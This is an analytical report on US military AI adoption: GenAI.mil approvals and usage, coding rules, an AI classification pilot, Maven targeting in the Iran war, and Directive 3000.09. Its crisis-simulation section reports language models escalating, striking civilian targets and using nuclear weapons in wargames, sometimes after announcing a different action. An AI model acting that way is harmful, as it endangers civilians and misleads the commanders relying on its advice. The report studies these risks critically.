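The department assigns cloud services an "Impact Level" according to the sensitivity of the data they may hold. The three models on GenAI.mil are approved for Level 5, which includes controlled unclassified information. Oliverio (2026), in *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform*, defines this as sensitive but unclassified government information that requires specific safeguards. Level 6 covers information up to secret, and Level 7 covers more highly classified work. A planner can therefore use ChatGPT to redraft a travel policy but must not paste in a secret operations order. If that happens, security staff have to find and remove every copy from a system not built to hold it.

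Commercial models are also moving towards the classified networks. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) lists agreements with seven companies for Levels 6 and 7, and the Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* adds Oracle as an eighth. These agreements did not immediately produce a service for all staff. In September, James Mazol, the deputy under secretary for research and engineering, still described extending frontier models to the secret and top-secret networks as a plan, according to Harper's *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (2026).

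A vendor can host government data in separate data centres, or use software to wall it off inside an ordinary commercial cloud. Google does the latter. In Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google's latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026), Google executive Karen Dahut says this gets the company's commercial software accredited faster than its competitors' software. She was promoting a product, but a company can plausibly update one cloud faster than two. However, the separation then depends on software, which someone can misconfigure.

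After the hosting approval, an official must accept the risk of running the service on a particular network by granting an authorization to operate (ATO). The official's evidence mostly concerns intruders, access rights and data loss, so an ATO provides little assurance that the model does its work well. A model could omit important information from every intelligence summary and still meet the security requirements.

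### The 30-day rule

Approval usually takes much longer than the 30 days the January strategy allows for getting a newly released model to users. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) reports that an authorization to operate (ATO) usually takes three to six months or more in the Army, Navy and Air Force, the three services it examines. If a vendor releases a new model every two months and approval takes four months, the approved model will be two versions old when staff first use it.

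The approval process suits software that changes slowly. When a payroll program is updated, its developers can list what they changed, and assessors can focus on those parts. A new language model may behave differently on any task, even if the system around it stays the same, so its developers cannot provide such a list. Assessors can either repeat all their tests, which takes time, or assume that the old results still apply.

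On GenAI.mil, the delay seems to depend heavily on whether the vendor is already on the platform. Hegseth said in January that Grok would go live that month, according to Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, but users did not get it until the end of August. ChatGPT arrived on the same day, "after months of security testing", according to Tucker in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). Google's updates were faster. Gemini 3.1 Pro took eight weeks, still almost twice the limit. Gemini 3.5 Flash later reached Level 5 on the day of its public release, according to a speaker quoted by AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists.

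Officials most likely approve a vendor's cloud service once and then treat each new model as an update to it. If so, the 30-day rule is realistic for established suppliers but almost impossible for new ones. The rule would favour the companies that arrived first, even though NSPM-11 directs agencies to use a range of suppliers. Same-day release also leaves no time to test a new model on military tasks before staff can use it, unless the vendor provides it early.

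### Shared approvals and the waiver board

The January strategy tries to shorten the process through "ATO reciprocity", under which one office accepts another's approval instead of repeating the assessment, as often happens now. Courtney describes a similar problem in performance testing: if the Air Force certified a model that predicts faults in aircraft engines and the Navy wanted to adapt it for ship turbines, the Navy's testers would start again and wouldn't even be required to read the Air Force's results.

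Some repeated assessment is useful, however. The Army requires a separate assessment for each setting, and its computers range from cloud systems at home bases to disconnected devices in the field. A disconnected device may miss security updates, for example, so an approval for the cloud does not show that the same software is safe on that device. An office that reuses another office's approval still needs to compare its own network, data and intended use with those the approval covered.

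A project can ask the Barrier Removal Board to waive a non-statutory rule that still blocks it. The under secretary for research and engineering sets up the board and also receives the progress reports on the main AI projects. The official responsible for keeping those projects moving therefore has a lot of influence over which rules they can skip. The strategy does not require the board to publish its waivers or to consult the testers whose rules it waives.

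Courtney's more practical objection is that the board deals with obstacles case by case, after a project has run into them. Courtney would prefer a permanent certification route, with different levels of scrutiny, that lets one service accept another's model by default. This would probably save more time than individual waivers, and outsiders could examine the standard. But it would take longer to set up, because the services would have to agree on what counts as sufficient evidence before it could begin.

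When an office refuses to share data, the same under secretary can resolve the dispute or refer it to the Deputy Secretary. The seven-day deadline applies only to justifying a refusal. The strategy sets no time limit for an office that does not reply.

### What users can do with GenAI.mil

Early users found the platform secure but awkward. *A first look at GenAI.mil* (Rugge and Schaeffer, January 2026) reported that it could analyse PDFs and spreadsheets and turn documents into slides. However, users had to upload their files again for every new query. The platform also had no application programming interface (API) through which other programs, such as planning and logistics software, could use it.

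GenAI.mil now has an API and agents, whose absence was the subject of two of the best-known complaints about the platform. Both were available by the time Schaeffer wrote again that spring, in DefenseScoop's *Improved but incomplete*, but neither worked well. The API often failed to connect. Agents could use public sources and uploaded files but could not reach email or SharePoint, where many offices keep their documents. Schaeffer built an agent that prepared a news brief every morning but could not email it to anyone.

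The August additions probably solved at least part of the problem of repeated uploads. *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* (Lopez) reports that Grok came with "persistent projects" and ChatGPT with files and projects. The launch announcements it quotes do not mention access to email or SharePoint, so the tools may still lack it.

This limit also protects users by preventing agents from emailing sensitive files to the wrong person. Most GenAI.mil agents appear to be separate tools for staff, the lowest of the four degrees of integration. Connecting them to email and shared files would let them take actions, and someone would have to decide which ones need a person's approval. Cameron Stanley, who heads the central AI office, said in September that the department was reconsidering how it integrates agents.

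The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* said users would need no coding experience to build AI agents, and within five weeks staff had built more than 103,000, an official told Breaking Defense (2026). The official also reported 1.1 million sessions, where a session is one person using one agent once. That averages about 11 sessions per agent, and since a few popular agents may account for thousands each, many of the others have probably had very little use. When the vendor replaces the underlying model, instructions that worked before may produce different results. If updates are frequent, builders would need to recheck their agents often, and many probably won't.

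### User counts and evidence of better work

GenAI.mil spread quickly, but the published user figures conflict. Google's Dahut reported 500,000 users within a week of launch and a million within a month. In June, Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, reported 1.5 million *daily* users. Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, reported almost 1.7 million users in July. In late September, Mazol said that 1.7 million people had ever used the platform and about half a million used it nearly every day. Two days later, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a weekly figure higher than Mazol's total.

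Mazol may have been repeating the July number, or the officials may have counted different things, such as people and accounts. The June figure is hard to believe as a daily count if only half a million people used the platform almost daily three months later. The figures do support the conclusion that more than half of the department's staff have tried the platform and a substantial minority use it regularly.

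The starting point of 80,000 users also exaggerates the growth. The Air Force's chatbot, NIPRGPT, reached that number in its first three months in 2024, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*. It had 700,000 users when the Air Force closed it in December 2025 to make way for GenAI.mil. Part of the new platform's growth therefore came from people switching from NIPRGPT. CDAO (2026), the department's central AI office under its former name, also announced that its policy-search application would move to GenAI.mil in June.

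Hegseth told all staff in December to log in and use AI every day, so a high login count partly reflects compliance with that instruction. DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025) cites sources who said the platform launched without comprehensive guides or formal training. The official announcement, CDAO's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), offered free training, and by August there were live and recorded courses for each model. The number of users who have completed a course would be more informative than the number who have logged in.

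There is much less evidence that AI improves the work. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that AI could draft an annual report to Congress in five hours instead of 200, according to Fortune (2026). Saving that much time would matter because the number of reports that Congress requires from the department rose from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020. But Michael was describing a draft and did not say how long staff would need to check and correct it. Another official, Jacob Glassman, praised a report that a short-staffed team had produced with GenAI.mil but did not identify it, so outsiders cannot examine it. As of June, the department had published no error rates for GenAI.mil. A fair test would assign similar reports to teams with and without AI, count all the hours, including corrections, and have reviewers look for errors without knowing which team wrote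 each report.

It is also unclear who would commission such a test. An anonymous source told Vincent in November that the Super Intelligence Office's director for the Maven Smart System, which the military uses for targeting and planning, no longer held that post, and that several other senior posts were vacant.

Stanley told the September conference that the spread of AI into everything "scares me, mainly because of capacity", since there is too little computing power to run it all. The Army had already reinstated limits on Ask Sage, a separate AI tool, after troops used up their allowance sooner than expected, as Hale reported in *US Army forced to reinstate limits on AI token usage* (2026). Stanley wants models of the right size for each task, which is hard to reconcile with a strategy that demands the "latest and greatest" models and bases future funding partly on how much people use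 them.

### Rules for code written with AI

The department has set more detailed rules for programmers than for office users. An instruction on software, in force since 8 September 2026, encourages developers to use AI but treats its code as "unverified input". Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, describes the main requirements:

- AI-generated code must go through the same reviews and security tests as code written by hand.
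- A person must approve any AI-generated change to functions that are critical to security or safety.
- Teams must record which models, versions and significant datasets they used.
- Staff may not enter the department's non-public code into AI tools that it does not run or has not approved.

Developers remain fully accountable for the result. The record of model versions is especially useful under a 30-day cycle. If a model is found to introduce a security flaw, engineers can use the record to find the software written with it instead of inspecting everything.

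Review is the instruction's weak point because a developer with an AI tool can produce code much faster than a colleague can read it. The instruction will only work if teams slow down or find more reviewers. Components must also check that an AI-enabled system meets its performance benchmarks before deployment and keep monitoring it afterwards. This is more than an ATO requires, but the Barrier Removal Board can waive departmental rules like these.

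### The classification pilot

In October 2026 the department announced a small-scale test of AI that helps decide which information is secret, a task in which errors would be harder to undo. Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the test to begin within six months. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) reports that the test will use an Air Force system called the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME). If the test succeeds, ACME is to become the single authoritative reference for the department's original classification decisions, which specially designated officials have made until now. The Pentagon did not immediately say which AI models ACME will use.

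An Air Force notice to industry described outdated guidance, high error rates, frequent over-classification and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages in the existing classification system. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, agrees that over-classification is a problem, partly because it keeps information from allies who need it. Automation could reduce over-classification, but Wallin warns that software could also make mistakes faster, and that an adversary might piece together a secret from several documents that are harmless on their own. A tool that judges one page at a time would miss that risk.

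Marking a document too low is the more serious error, because an official can correct a document marked too high, but no one can recall a secret once an adversary has read it. If ACME processed the whole backlog and marked one page in a thousand too low, it would put 140,000 pages at risk, even though its overall accuracy might look excellent. The pilot therefore needs to report the two error rates separately and compare each with human classifiers' rate on the same documents. Wallin questioned whether the pilot is long enough.

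## AI in targeting and military planning

US forces use the Maven Smart System to find targets, choose weapons for them and check the results. Palantir, a data-software company, builds the system for the Pentagon. Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 as an attempt to search drone video with image-recognition models. Palantir became the main industry partner after Google left in 2018 over employee protests, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the think tank CSIS. More than 100,000 personnel now use the system, Harper reported in September 2026 (*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

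### From sensor to strike

Before Maven, staff moved information about a target from one system to the next by hand. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, as saying that Maven replaced "six, eight, ten" of these systems. The table follows one target through the process. It draws on CSIS's account of public demonstrations and the vetting procedure described in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a syndicated Washington Post report.

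| Step | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Collects feeds from satellites, drones, radar and intercepted communications | Decide what to watch |
| Object detection | Marks possible vehicles, people or equipment in images | Confirm or correct the labels |
| Fusion of sources | Shows all the feeds on one map | Judge whether the sources agree |
| Target nomination | Suggests targets, supplies coordinates and ranks them by importance | Check the intelligence and nominate targets |
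| Matching of weapons | Ranks the available aircraft and other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike | Choose one |
| Approval | Presents the information | Lawyers review the target, and a commander, usually a three-star officer, approves or rejects it |
| Strike | Passes on the order | Carry out the attack |
| Damage assessment | Reviews images and reports, and proposes new targets | Decide whether to strike again |

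Data fusion probably saves the most labour. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. By 2024, Central Command's version of Maven, used by the command that runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. In an interview with Al-Monitor (2026), Aalok Mehta of CSIS called Maven "essentially an overlay" on such sources.

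An overlay is out of date when its underlying data is. The Defense Intelligence Agency keeps a database of thousands of potential targets, and each entry has an agency responsible for updating it. If nobody has updated an entry for years, Maven can supply exact coordinates for a building that has since changed use. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the Pentagon's early work on AI in combat, told the Post that supplying current and accurate data is the biggest challenge.

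The military can also shift work from people to software, which would move it from the right-hand column of the table to the middle one. A Palantir representative told Janes about an arrangement in which the company's software sends a target directly to an aircraft's fire-control computer, so the pilot only has to release the missile. Palantir's UK defence lead added that armed forces can automate targeting as far as they want within the law. The software would work with fewer people than the table shows, and they are involved because of military procedure and the department's rule on human judgement.

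### Image recognition and language models

Maven contains two different kinds of AI. The older is computer vision, which developers train on large collections of labelled images until it can find particular objects in new ones. Maven draws a yellow box around each possible target on an analyst's screen.

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven are now dated. Katrina Manson's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (Bloomberg, February 2024) reported that soldiers in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven, whose accuracy fell below 30 percent in snow. CSIS believes performance has improved dramatically since then but gives no newer accuracy figure.

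Even a correct detection does not establish that the object is a lawful target. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that US personnel had missed, though it could not identify the occupants. The ground commander called in an attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts a survivor's statement that the occupants were farm labourers on their way home. Two of them died. The US military rejected the survivor's claim of civilian harm.

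Maven later gained language models. In November 2024 Palantir announced it would bring Anthropic's Claude to classified networks, and Claude then powered Maven's language functions. Users can ask the system questions in plain English, search documents they have uploaded and build assistants for particular jobs. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, told Manson that the models can also find patterns across thousands of image detections, help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions and develop possible courses of action.

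Computer vision detectors and language models need different tests. Testers can compare a detector's output with labelled photographs and count the errors. A language model's explanation of why an enemy brigade has moved is harder to check, because there may be no agreed answer, and the staff may not learn that the explanation was wrong until the brigade attacks. A language model can also make a detector's mistakes more convincing. If a detector mistakes ten farm trucks for missile launchers, a language model's summary of "launcher movements" may look more credible than any of the ten detections.

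### Speed and staffing

In exercises that the 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven could match a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff, according to an assessment quoted by CSIS. Manson's 2024 article quoted a targeting officer who could approve up to 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That reduces the average time for each target from two minutes to 45 seconds.

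An anonymous official later told Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had added a further fivefold increase. CSIS repeats these estimates without explaining how they were measured. These figures all describe output, and none shows how many targets were wrong. CSIS nevertheless concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". Supporting that claim would require comparing the error rates of the small team and the large one on the same targets.

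### Maven becomes a formal program

On 9 March 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make Maven a program of record, a formally approved program with its own place in the budget. Feinberg wrote that this would provide stable funding, according to DefenseScoop (2026). DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) gives the deadline for the transition as 30 September, the end of the fiscal year.

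The order moved the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's share of oversight to the central AI office and put the Army in charge of contracts. Bloomberg (2026) reported that Feinberg also promised rigorous testing standards and clear lines of accountability. He did so nine days after the start of a war in which US forces were already using Maven. Accountability has been slow to follow. In November, Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm to Vincent who directed the program.

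Maven has continued to spread, and the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). The department has requested $2.3 billion for fiscal year 2027 for Maven and the Joint Fires Network, a related battle management system. The two are supposed to connect sensors and commanders across all the services. But the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found in April 2025 that the Pentagon still had no framework for guiding that wider effort or measuring its progress.

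### Use in the war against Iran

The United States and Israel began their air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed that US forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data. He said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* noted that he did not name any system.

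In June, the government filed a sworn statement by Stanley in a lawsuit over an xAI data centre. Stanley credited Maven with enabling US forces to strike 2,000 targets with over 2,000 munitions within 96 hours, according to Dawn's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*. Stanley also said that a government version of xAI's Grok was in use within Project Maven. eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* quotes Stanley praising Grok's contribution to efficiency. The quoted passages do not fully support either headline because they do not specify what Grok did during those 96 hours.

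Much of the detail comes from anonymous sources. Five people told the Washington Post that both the US and Israeli militaries were using Maven. People familiar with the US system said it combined Maven with Claude, and that Maven had suggested targets, supplied coordinates and ranked the targets by importance during planning. They also said the AI tools evaluated strikes afterwards. It remains unclear whether AI contributed to the strike on a school in Minab, which killed at least 175 people according to Iranian state media.

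The pace of the campaign is better documented. US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Many teams work at once and planners had prepared lists before the war, so officers could have spent longer than that reviewing each target. But three people familiar with US vetting told the Post that some older targets might not have received an updated review. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that by 8 April the White House had counted more than 13,000 targets in 38 days.

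Maven's contribution is harder to establish. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Cooper called the opening assault nearly "double the scale" of the 2003 attack on Iraq, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). The two comparisons may use different measures, but US forces could evidently attack on a large scale before they had Maven. The number of aircraft and missiles within range also limits the pace of strikes, however quickly software can produce a list of targets.

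### Agent Network and the Autonomous Warfare Command

In Maven, people move a target from one step to the next. AI agents could take over some of those steps under Agent Network, the battle-management project in the January 2026 AI strategy, but Hegseth did not specify which steps a person must still approve.

Thunderforge uses language models to draft operations plans and orders, then tests courses of action in automated wargames. The Department of Defense awarded the project to Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft in March 2025. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes its planned deployment to the commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific.

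Linking agents in this way saves time but allows errors to accumulate. Suppose one agent interprets the intelligence, a second selects targets, a third assigns weapons, a fourth plans the route and a fifth writes the order. If each is right 95 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the chain will be right only about 77 percent of the time. A person who reads only the final order may not see which agent made a mistake, so a check after the second agent could be more useful than another approval at the end.

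Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. It is supposed to combine purchasing with operations, so that engineers can adapt equipment as combat units learn what works. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a temporary team called Project Agincourt is preparing for the command's launch on 1 October 2027.

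The new command needs legislation. If Congress does not act, however, the Secretary can delegate existing authorities to it, according to an internal memo of 30 November that Vincent (2026) obtained and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The memo calls for discussions with Congress by the end of December and for a commander to be nominated by 7 January 2027. The command's approved mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying enemy equipment that costs more than the drones used against it. Using many cheap drones would also leave operators less time to supervise each one.

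### Language models in simulated crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues tested how five language models choose between restraint and force. Each model ran eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, ten times in each of three starting scenarios. Most models escalated, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons.

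Lamparth and colleagues added a human comparison in *Human vs. Machine* (2024). They gave 214 national security experts a fictional US–China crisis and asked language models to simulate teams of such experts. The experts and models broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive and changed their choices when the scenario changed. Both studies used models that are now several generations old.

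Drinkall studied targeting in 90 simulations with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. All three models sometimes chose civilian targets, which the law of war prohibits. Llama chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini chose 0.90. The models also accepted more civilian harm as a crisis went on, with the average score for simulated civilian casualties rising from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones.

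*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear-armed leaders in 21 games lasting 329 turns in total. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, from surrender to full nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to represent an accident.

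At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Full nuclear war occurred three times, twice because of the accident rule. Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. But the deadline games also had different storylines, so Payne could not fully isolate the effect of time pressure.

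The design of Payne's games probably encouraged escalation. Payne described one leader to the models as unpredictable and tolerant of risk, and some scenarios included the warning that "this opportunity may not come again". The games also had winners and losers. A model that played an aggressive character well in these games might give quite different advice to a cautious staff officer.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler test with a much larger sample. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, and the researchers varied the country involved and the wording to produce 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times by choosing from a fixed set of options shown in random order, which produced about 380,000 answers.

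In the crisis scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of their answers. The lowest and highest rates came from two Chinese models, ERNIE and GLM respectively. Nearly all of these answers were threats, and every model chose nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time. The country being advised affected the answers more than the wording did. Nuclear options made up 31 percent of answers when the model advised North Korea and 10 percent when it advised the United States. Some of this difference may reflect the countries' real policies rather than bias.

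Payne's 95 percent and the benchmark's 2 percent are closer than they look, because Payne counted games in which either side used a nuclear weapon at least once, and an average game had about 31 individual choices. If a model had an independent 2 percent chance of choosing nuclear use at each choice, about 47 percent of games would include it. The pressure of repeated moves, the characters and the deadlines could explain much of the remaining difference.

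### A model as one adviser among many

These experiments put the model in charge or compared it with human teams. In a headquarters, a model might instead draft three courses of action for people to review. An intelligence officer might find that one relies on old information, a lawyer might reject another, and the commander might ask for a fourth. The share of forceful answers in a simulation therefore does not predict the share of forceful decisions. Forceful answers matter more because they shape the options that reach the commander. If all three drafts involve a threat, the staff may spend the meeting comparing threats, and automation bias may make them less likely to look for an alternative.

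The models' inconsistency is the finding most directly applicable to staff work. Jensen and colleagues found that when a model was asked the same crisis question five times, all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of prompts. For 24 percent, the answers were split between nuclear and non-nuclear choices. An officer who asks once would see one confident recommendation, with no sign that asking again might produce the opposite. Planning software could ask the question several times and show how much the answers vary, but this would not identify the best option. Consistent answers are also not necessarily restrained, since Gemini was the most consistent model in the crisis scenarios and also chose nuclear use most often.

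The fixed list of options also limits the results. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 19 percent of crisis answers and 14 of 24 arms-control answers. All 14 proposed conditional cooperation, which the original list did not allow. The benchmark has no human baseline, so it cannot show whether experts would have been more consistent. A military version with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the public model.

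A more useful experiment would present many planning staffs with the same crisis, give half of them a model, and compare the plans they send to the commander. Lamparth and colleagues have shown that researchers can recruit enough experts for such a study. Until someone runs it, simulations are most useful for comparing models before purchase and for checking whether an update has changed a model's tendencies.

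### Faster warning and fewer civilian deaths

One argument for using AI in targeting is that it can review information that people never see. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, drones recorded some video that no analyst ever watched. In 2022 an executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one person would need 85 years to review one day of the company's images. A detector that flags a missile launcher within seconds, in footage that would otherwise go unwatched, may give troops time to take shelter.

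The same ability could protect civilians. Software could compare every site on a target list with recent images and flag any site that had changed. Satellite images showed that a wall had separated the Minab school from the neighbouring naval base since 2015, so this check might have caught the change. A map that shows civilians alongside military forces could also help a commander choose a smaller weapon or wait until a street is empty.

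The exercises support the claim that AI increases speed, but the war provides only weak evidence that it improves protection. By 10 March, Iranian drone attacks had fallen by 83 percent and ballistic missile attacks by 90 percent, according to General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Thousands of strikes would probably have reduced those attacks even without AI. An expert quoted by CBS News thought that the United States could fight without AI, but that this would be "less desirable".

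Shabibi examined US strikes in Somalia and found that civilian harm increased after Maven arrived there in December 2017, with no evidence that the software had reduced it. This counts against any claim that early Maven made strikes safer, but it does not show that Maven caused the increase, because President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier that year. The finding also may not apply to today's system, which is far more capable. A better test would compare civilian deaths in similar strikes with and without Maven. The Pentagon is best placed to do this, because the number of strikes in Iraq and Syria that used Maven's algorithms is still classified.

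Much depends on whether commanders use the time they save to check targets or to approve more of them. At the 2024 rate of 45 seconds per target, an officer could approve the old hourly total of 30 targets in under 23 minutes and spend the rest of the hour checking the doubtful ones, or approve 80 targets and check none of them further. Shanahan expects the pressure to find more targets to grow as a war speeds up, which is when those checks matter most.

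## Human judgement over the use of force

US policy does not require a person to approve every target that a weapon attacks. The main rule, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, was first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. It requires the department to design weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Officials and commentators often cite the directive as requiring a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must act before each attack, but Horowitz pointed out in War on the Rocks in 2025 that no such requirement exists.

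### What Directive 3000.09 requires

*DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". A commander may exercise this judgement long before a weapon fires. For instance, a commander could send a drone into one valley for an hour to attack any air-defence radar it finds, and nobody would have to approve each radar.

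The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if the operator can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A drone sent to attack a particular column of enemy tanks is therefore semi-autonomous. The same drone would be autonomous if it were sent to attack any tank of a certain model, because a model is not a specific group.

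Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that some weapons are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy, and that nothing in their hardware would stop them from choosing targets. Commanders need approval to use a weapon outside its category, so the safeguard in these cases is that they follow procedure.

| System | Status under the directive | Extra review by senior officials |
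|---|---|---|
| A missile that homes in on a ship an operator picked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| A ship's gun that fires on incoming missiles unless the crew stops it | Autonomous, but exempt as supervised local defence | No |
| A drone that searches an area and attacks any vehicle of a given model | Autonomous | Yes, twice |
| A program that chooses and disables enemy computers by itself | Outside the directive as a cyber capability | No |
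| An unarmed surveillance drone | Outside the directive | No |

All autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must undergo testing, including those exempt from the senior review. Testers must use realistic conditions and an adaptive adversary, look for unanticipated behaviour, and check that safety features still work after software changes. A weapon that cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended must break off or request operator input. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes the directive as lacking specific testing protocols for AI. The directive does require tests of the AI's robustness, but it sets no pass mark. Developers must reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives, and the officials who judge each weapon decide what level is acceptable.

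The senior review applies to autonomous weapons outside the exemptions. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development. The weapon needs a second approval before it enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. The officials check that the design allows human judgement and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed it. A substantial change to the algorithms, the targets or the setting requires a new review.

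Breaking Defense cites a 2019 statement that no weapon had yet needed the directive's review. One possible reason is that the rule deterred developers. According to Lawfare, some leaders in the department treated the review as a barrier to autonomous weapons in general, and the 2023 version was mainly an attempt to clarify its scope.

The Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver clause does not cover the directive's separate section on testing. The department has 30 days to report to Congress the reason for a waiver, the weapon involved and the expected duration, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's summary of the notification rule. The notice may include a classified annex, so the public may never learn of a particular waiver.

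### Why targeting software can fall outside the rule

The directive applies only to weapons. The department can treat software that ranks targets at a headquarters as an information system, because the software does not carry or fire munitions. The directive's requirements for testing, clear displays and senior review would then not apply, although other departmental rules on software and the law of war still would.

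A lawyer could challenge that reading by arguing that targeting software is part of a weapon system, which the Pentagon's dictionary defines as one or more weapons together with the related equipment they need. The software would still not go before the senior officials, because the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon expressly allows software to find, track and identify possible targets, bring them to an operator's attention and rank the ones selected. As long as a person makes the selection, the combination of weapon and software is semi-autonomous and exempt from review.

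Suppose software examines 500 buildings and presents ten as likely command posts. An officer selects three, and aircraft strike them. The officer made the selection that the directive addresses, but the software ruled out 490 buildings that the officer never considered, and its ranking probably influenced which of the ten the officer considered first. If the software mistook clinics with large radio masts for command posts, the officer may have been choosing among clinics.

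CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole software chain, from sensor feeds to the decision to strike, as a weapon system in its own right. This would bring scrutiny to the part of the process where target selection now happens. But it is hard to decide which software to include, because weather forecasts and fuel tables also shape strikes. A narrower rule could cover only software that nominates or ranks targets, which would include Maven but exclude fuel tables.

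### The overdue update

NSPM-11's deadline for updating the directive passed on 3 September 2026. The memorandum also requires a yearly review. The White House's stated purposes are to keep up with AI's capabilities, ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command, and match the memorandum's general policy. The instruction does not require the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" to be kept or removed.

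No revised version appears to have become public by early December, and Vincent's report on the November memo about the Autonomous Warfare Command does not mention one. The 2023 text is the latest that outsiders can examine, so they can only guess what the update changes.

Senators had raised concerns before the deadline passed. Gallego (2026) calls the directive the core Pentagon policy in this area. In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego asked how the department would protect troops and allies if a revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Army Times' *Pentagon policy isn’t keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue* (2026) reports that the administration wanted to raise the budget of the Pentagon's working group on autonomous systems from $225 million to $55 billion in one year. Spending on that scale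 could produce far more candidates for the senior review than its three officials have handled before.

Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes provisions in the Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence act. The provisions largely follow a bill by Senators Coons and Reed. If Congress enacts them, they would write the senior review into statute and specify what human judgement requires: supervision by operators, a way to intervene or end an attack, a fail-safe that restores manual control, adequate monitoring data, and records of the data and logic behind each target selection. In the same draft, the committee urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI.

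### Nuclear weapons

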